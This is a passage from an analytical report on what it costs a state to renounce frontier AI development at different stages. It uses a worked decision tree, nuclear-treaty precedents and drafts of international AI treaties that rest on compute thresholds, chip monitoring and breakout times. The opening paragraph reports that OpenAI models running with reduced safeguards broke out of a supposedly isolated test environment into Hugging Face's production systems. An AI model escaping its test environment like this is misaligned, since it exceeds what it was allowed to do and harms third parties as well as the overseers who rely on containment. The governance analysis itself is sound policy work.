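**Harms from success** reduce the value of the prize, and the simple tree leaves them out. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, got into Hugging Face's production systems. A state developer could cause the same kind of accident, and a less experienced team might be more likely to.

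An expected harm of about 71 would reduce the prize to its break-even level. A 1 per cent chance of causing $7.1 trillion of damage is an expected harm of that size. Whether to count damage abroad is a political choice, and a government that ignores it will find the programme more attractive than its neighbours do. A failed attempt can also cause some harms, since a model does not have to be the best in the world to break into someone else's network. The analyst should subtract those harms from the 6 as well as from the 400.

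## Legal and treaty texts: where a renunciation would cut the tree

Neighbours who would bear part of the programme's harms may ask a state to promise never to build a frontier model. The state's loss from making this promise, L, is the tree's value with the renounced branches minus its value without them, both calculated from the state's position in the tree when it makes the promise. L depends on which stage the state renounces and how far the programme has progressed.

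### What the promise costs at each stage

In the worked tree, a promise that covers only the frontier attempt has these costs, in billions of dollars:

| What the state has | Value with every branch | Value without the frontier attempt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.56 | 0 | 3.56 |
| A team | 5.70 | 0 | 5.70 |
| A team and compute | 13.86 | 2.4 | 11.46 |
| A base model as well | 25.1 | 6 | 19.1 |

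A state with a machine can still train a base model, which is worth −2 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.4. A state with only a team would have to spend 4 for a 70 per cent chance at that 2.4, so it should stop. Because a team has no other value in this tree, a state with nothing should not start, even though the promise concerns only the last stage.

The state loses more than five times as much by making the same promise at the end as at the start (19.1 instead of 3.56). By the end, it has paid for three stages and survived risks that end two programmes in three. At the start, a one-in-three chance of losing 19.1 is an expected loss of 6.4, but promising early also avoids an expected loss of 2.9 on stages that no longer lead anywhere, which reduces the loss to 3.56.

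If the odds of reaching the frontier are 10 per cent or less, the promise costs nothing at any stage, because the state would stop with its base model anyway. The record of past attempts is consistent with odds above or below that figure, so negotiators could reasonably disagree about whether the promise costs nothing or billions. A right to withdraw would reduce any loss.

Suppose the state with a machine renounces the base model too. It is left with 2 instead of 2.4, so the wider promise adds only 0.4 to the loss. This small figure comes from the cost of the base model, its odds, and the difference it makes to what the state owns:

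−2 + 0.6 × (6 − 2) = 0.4

The wider promise would add 1.6 if the odds were 90 per cent, and 5.2 if the model and machine were worth 14 together. It would add nothing if the machine alone were worth 4, because the state would then do better to leave the machine to its scientists.

The losses are reversed for a state that wants only a modest model. Suppose it has a machine worth 0.1, pays 0.1 for a model with a 90 per cent chance of success, and would value the model and machine together at 2. It would lose nothing by renouncing the frontier, but would lose 1.6 of the 1.7 that its programme is worth by renouncing the base model.

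### Three nuclear lines

Diplomats faced a similar choice about where to cut the tree for nuclear technology. Power stations need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium, and the machines that enrich it can also make material for bombs.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 cuts the tree late. vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* summarises Article II as barring states without nuclear weapons from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring them. Article IV, in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. A party can therefore train engineers, build reactors and, under inspection, enrich uranium.

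Nearly every state has accepted this line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from the NPT for a draft AI treaty, counts 191 parties to the NPT. The paper also notes the NPT's main weakness, which is that North Korea joined, left, and built weapons despite sanctions.

The United Arab Emirates accepted a renunciation that cuts the tree at an earlier point. Article 7 of the U.S. government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) with the UAE rules out enrichment and reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, on Emirati territory. No American partner had accepted such an obligation in this type of agreement before. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

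The UAE gave up little that it wanted. American testimony published by the Acronym Institute cited the UAE as an example of a country that had decided it could benefit fully from civil nuclear energy without making its own fuel. In return, it could buy reactors, and Washington promised to "endeavor" to keep fuel supplies reliable. The United States also confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no worse than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. This protects a state that renounces something first if a neighbour later negotiates a better deal.

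The agreement lasts 30 years, but Article 7 stays in force as long as American nuclear material or equipment remains in the UAE. If the UAE breaks Article 7, Washington can end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand its equipment back at fair market value. Article 12 preserves the UAE's rights under the NPT, so the UAE still has the right to enrich but has promised not to do so on its own territory.

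Under an AI version, a state would give up training in exchange for assured access to foreign models. Suppose the assurance is worth 5 to the state if the supplier keeps its word and nothing otherwise. A state with nothing, which loses 3.56 by promising, should accept only if it thinks the supplier is at least 71 per cent likely to keep its word. A duty to "endeavor" would offer little reassurance after June 2026. A country can stockpile uranium and store open-weight models, but it cannot store access to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

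Iran's deal with six world powers, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), capped its enrichment programme for fixed periods instead of closing a stage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists the limits. For ten years Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and only of the oldest type. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the product, down from about 10,000.

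The deal was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb after breaking its commitments. An overview from the Office of Senator Manchin put this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year during the deal's first decade. The Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that Iran could begin building and storing advanced centrifuges by the eighth year, which would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

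The limits did not last long enough to test that worry. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had kept its engineers and many of its machines, so it could resume quickly once the deal failed. A late or partial cut always carries this risk, because the equipment and skills it preserves for civilian use are largely the same ones a country needs to resume.

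### Draft limits on AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the motive for their draft: catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would accept these limits:

- No training run above 10²⁴ operations.
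- No more than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement.
- Approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² operations.
- A declared, monitored site for any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025.

Other drafts set the threshold for a ban far higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Among these, Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁵ operations, while Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would prohibit it above 10²⁷.

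Some measurable thresholds trigger obligations rather than a renunciation. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a treaty proposal that similarly uses a compute threshold to trigger audits and oversight.

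The table converts each line into the cost of a final training run, using the efficiency of the Swiss Apertus run and $2 per GPU-hour. It also counts how many of the eight national models trained from scratch, from Falcon-40B to A.X K1, would have crossed each line.

| Line (operations) | Proposal or law | Effect above the line | Cost of a run at the line | National models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
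| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | $18,000 | 8 of 8 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban | $1.8 million | 5 of 8 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | $18 million | 0 of 8 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties | $18 million | 0 of 8 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban | $1.8 billion | 0 of 8 |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out most of the base model stage, including Apertus, which used nearly seven times that much. A ban above 10²⁵ falls between the base model and the frontier attempt, so it would allow every national model so far but rule out anything like GPT-5. A threshold of 10²⁷ is about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, so it would have restricted nobody in 2025. A tenfold change in the threshold can therefore determine whether a state gives up one stage or two.

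Even the strictest draft would narrowly permit adaptation. Assuming the Swiss team's efficiency, Singapore's adaptation of a large Llama model took roughly 8.5 × 10²² operations, which is under the 10²³ limit for older models.

The approval rule could restrict a state more than its low threshold suggests. Above 10²² operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after the developer had handed over its training code and given access to its data. A government that wanted its own model to depend less on Washington or Beijing would therefore need permission from both to train one. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which would reduce the civilian loss.

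A fixed threshold also permits more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a team could match Apertus within the 10²⁴ limit in less than two years. That would help a state that wanted a useful domestic model, but it would also allow dangerous abilities. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, which extends the renunciation into the talent stage.

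Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different kind of limit, under which AI companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their computing for research into more capable models. The companies would disclose how they divide their computing, and an auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by about a year. The proposal is aimed at companies with customers to serve. It would restrict a national developer with few users much more, because the developer would need nearly seven times as much computing as its research required, and another use for the rest.

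These agreements would bind many states at once. If rivals stop too, the state gains from their restraint, and the analyst should subtract this gain from L. In the worked tree, a state with nothing should sign if it values the restraint of others at more than 3.56, while the threshold for a state with a base model is 19.1. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so the gain depends heavily on who else signs.

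None of the international drafts is close to taking effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places such proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Many rely on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues instead propose putting inspectors next to the chips, which is simpler but more intrusive.

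### Four places to cut

A renunciation could cover talent, compute, the training run or the release of the finished model. Release isn't a separate stage in the tree, but a state could offer not to release any frontier model it trains.

| Cut point | Can outsiders check it? | Civilian value lost | Time needed to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Poorly | Nearly everything, including skill at adapting foreign models | Years |
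| Compute | Well for very large sites, poorly for small ones | Shared machines for science and for running stored models | 4 to 12 months for a large site, if someone sells the chips |
| Training run | Only with access to the machine | A large domestic model | About three months for a run of 10²⁵ operations |
| Release | Easily for publication, poorly for secret use | Most public and commercial use | As little as a day |

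Talent is hard to measure because skilled people can change employers, job titles or countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They propose that governments interview researchers in neighbouring fields and protect whistleblowers. That might expose a large secret project, but a university group working on a new method would be harder to spot because it looks much like any other. A state that gives up its specialists also loses people who could advise it on which foreign model to buy.

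Compute offers the best physical evidence. One company makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and another fabricates nearly all of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips from the factory even under a low threshold. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but has matched only 15 per cent of them to a building.

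Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 4,096 chips used to train Apertus would draw perhaps 5 to 7 megawatts. A secret cluster large enough to train a national base model could therefore go undetected by satellite, while a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips probably could not. Scher and colleagues similarly expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

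The number of chips also determines the breakout time, much as the number of centrifuges did for Iran. At the efficiency of the Swiss training run, one H100 performs about 10²² operations a year. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| H100s | Operations a year | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10²³ | About 3,000 years |
| 4,096 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 12 years |
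| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 6 months |

A more efficient team could shorten these times by a factor of about three, and experiments would lengthen them. Either way, a state with a few thousand chips that wanted to break its promise would have to buy many more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that the other parties could respond if an outsider began to build.

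Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. If it then pursued superintelligence, it would remain subject to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. This right to withdraw is of very little use to a state with a machine and a base model, because it would lose both the machine and the frontier branch by leaving.

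**The training run** can be measured by the amount of computing it uses, but an inspector who sees a data centre only from outside knows how much computing it could do and not what it is doing. Most research compute goes on work other than the final run, so a cap on that run alone would miss most of the activity. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and large searches over training settings as training runs too. They acknowledge that computing is only a proxy, which they use because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

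This cut leaves a state with more than any other cut that keeps it from having a frontier model. The state keeps its team and its machine, and it can run existing models for hospitals and ministries. Because it keeps both, it could also resume quickly. With 4,096 chips already running, a team could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three months.

Renouncing **release** offers the least protection to anyone worried about how the state might use the model. Outsiders can see whether a state publishes a model or sells access to it, but not whether its intelligence service uses one. The state could also reverse its decision at once, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5 within a day of the controls ending.

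In the tree, a promise not to release the model keeps the frontier branch but reduces the prize. The break-even prize stays at 329 for a state with nothing and about 273 for one that already has a base model. Since much of the assumed prize of 400 reflects what customers would pay, a binding promise never to sell could end the programme almost as surely as a ban on training. A state that continued anyway would presumably want the model for defence or espionage, so the promise would do little to reassure its neighbours.

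### Early or late

Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training no longer contains it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues, would let people keep running existing systems because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a later model were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it. This is a strong reason to cut the tree before the frontier attempt, but a weaker reason to forbid training a base model well behind systems that anyone can download.

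Those who favour cutting the tree at compute or talent can also point to Iran. A state that keeps its machines and experts can resume in months, perhaps before others agree on a response. Chips also spread, so each year of delay leaves more of them to find. Scher and colleagues consider the most extreme version, in which governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, and a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject it to preserve the safe use of existing models.

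For the state making the promise, however, a late cut is never worse than an early one, because it removes fewer branches and the state can decline to use those that remain. In the worked tree, a state with nothing loses 3.56 wherever the cut falls. In the modest programme, with 0.3 spent on talent and 0.2 on the machine, the tree is worth about 0.5 to a state with nothing. The state loses all of that if it renounces compute, but none of it if it renounces only the frontier. Anyone who asks for the earlier cut should therefore expect to offer something in return, as Washington did with reactors and fuel.

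A state can choose when to make the promise separately from which stage to renounce. It can promise before it has spent anything, when its loss is smallest, and still renounce only the frontier attempt. This seems the better choice for most states. Under a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations and a monitored limit of a few thousand chips, a state could still train a model like Apertus, but would need about 12 years to repeat Grok 4's training on its own hardware.

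But those 12 years assume that training methods don't improve. If the number of operations required keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the same 4,096 chips could produce a model of Grok 4's ability in a little over three years, including the time the team spends waiting for better methods before it starts. To keep the frontier attempt out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly or restrict research, and either would eventually limit the base model stage, which the late line was meant to leave unrestricted.
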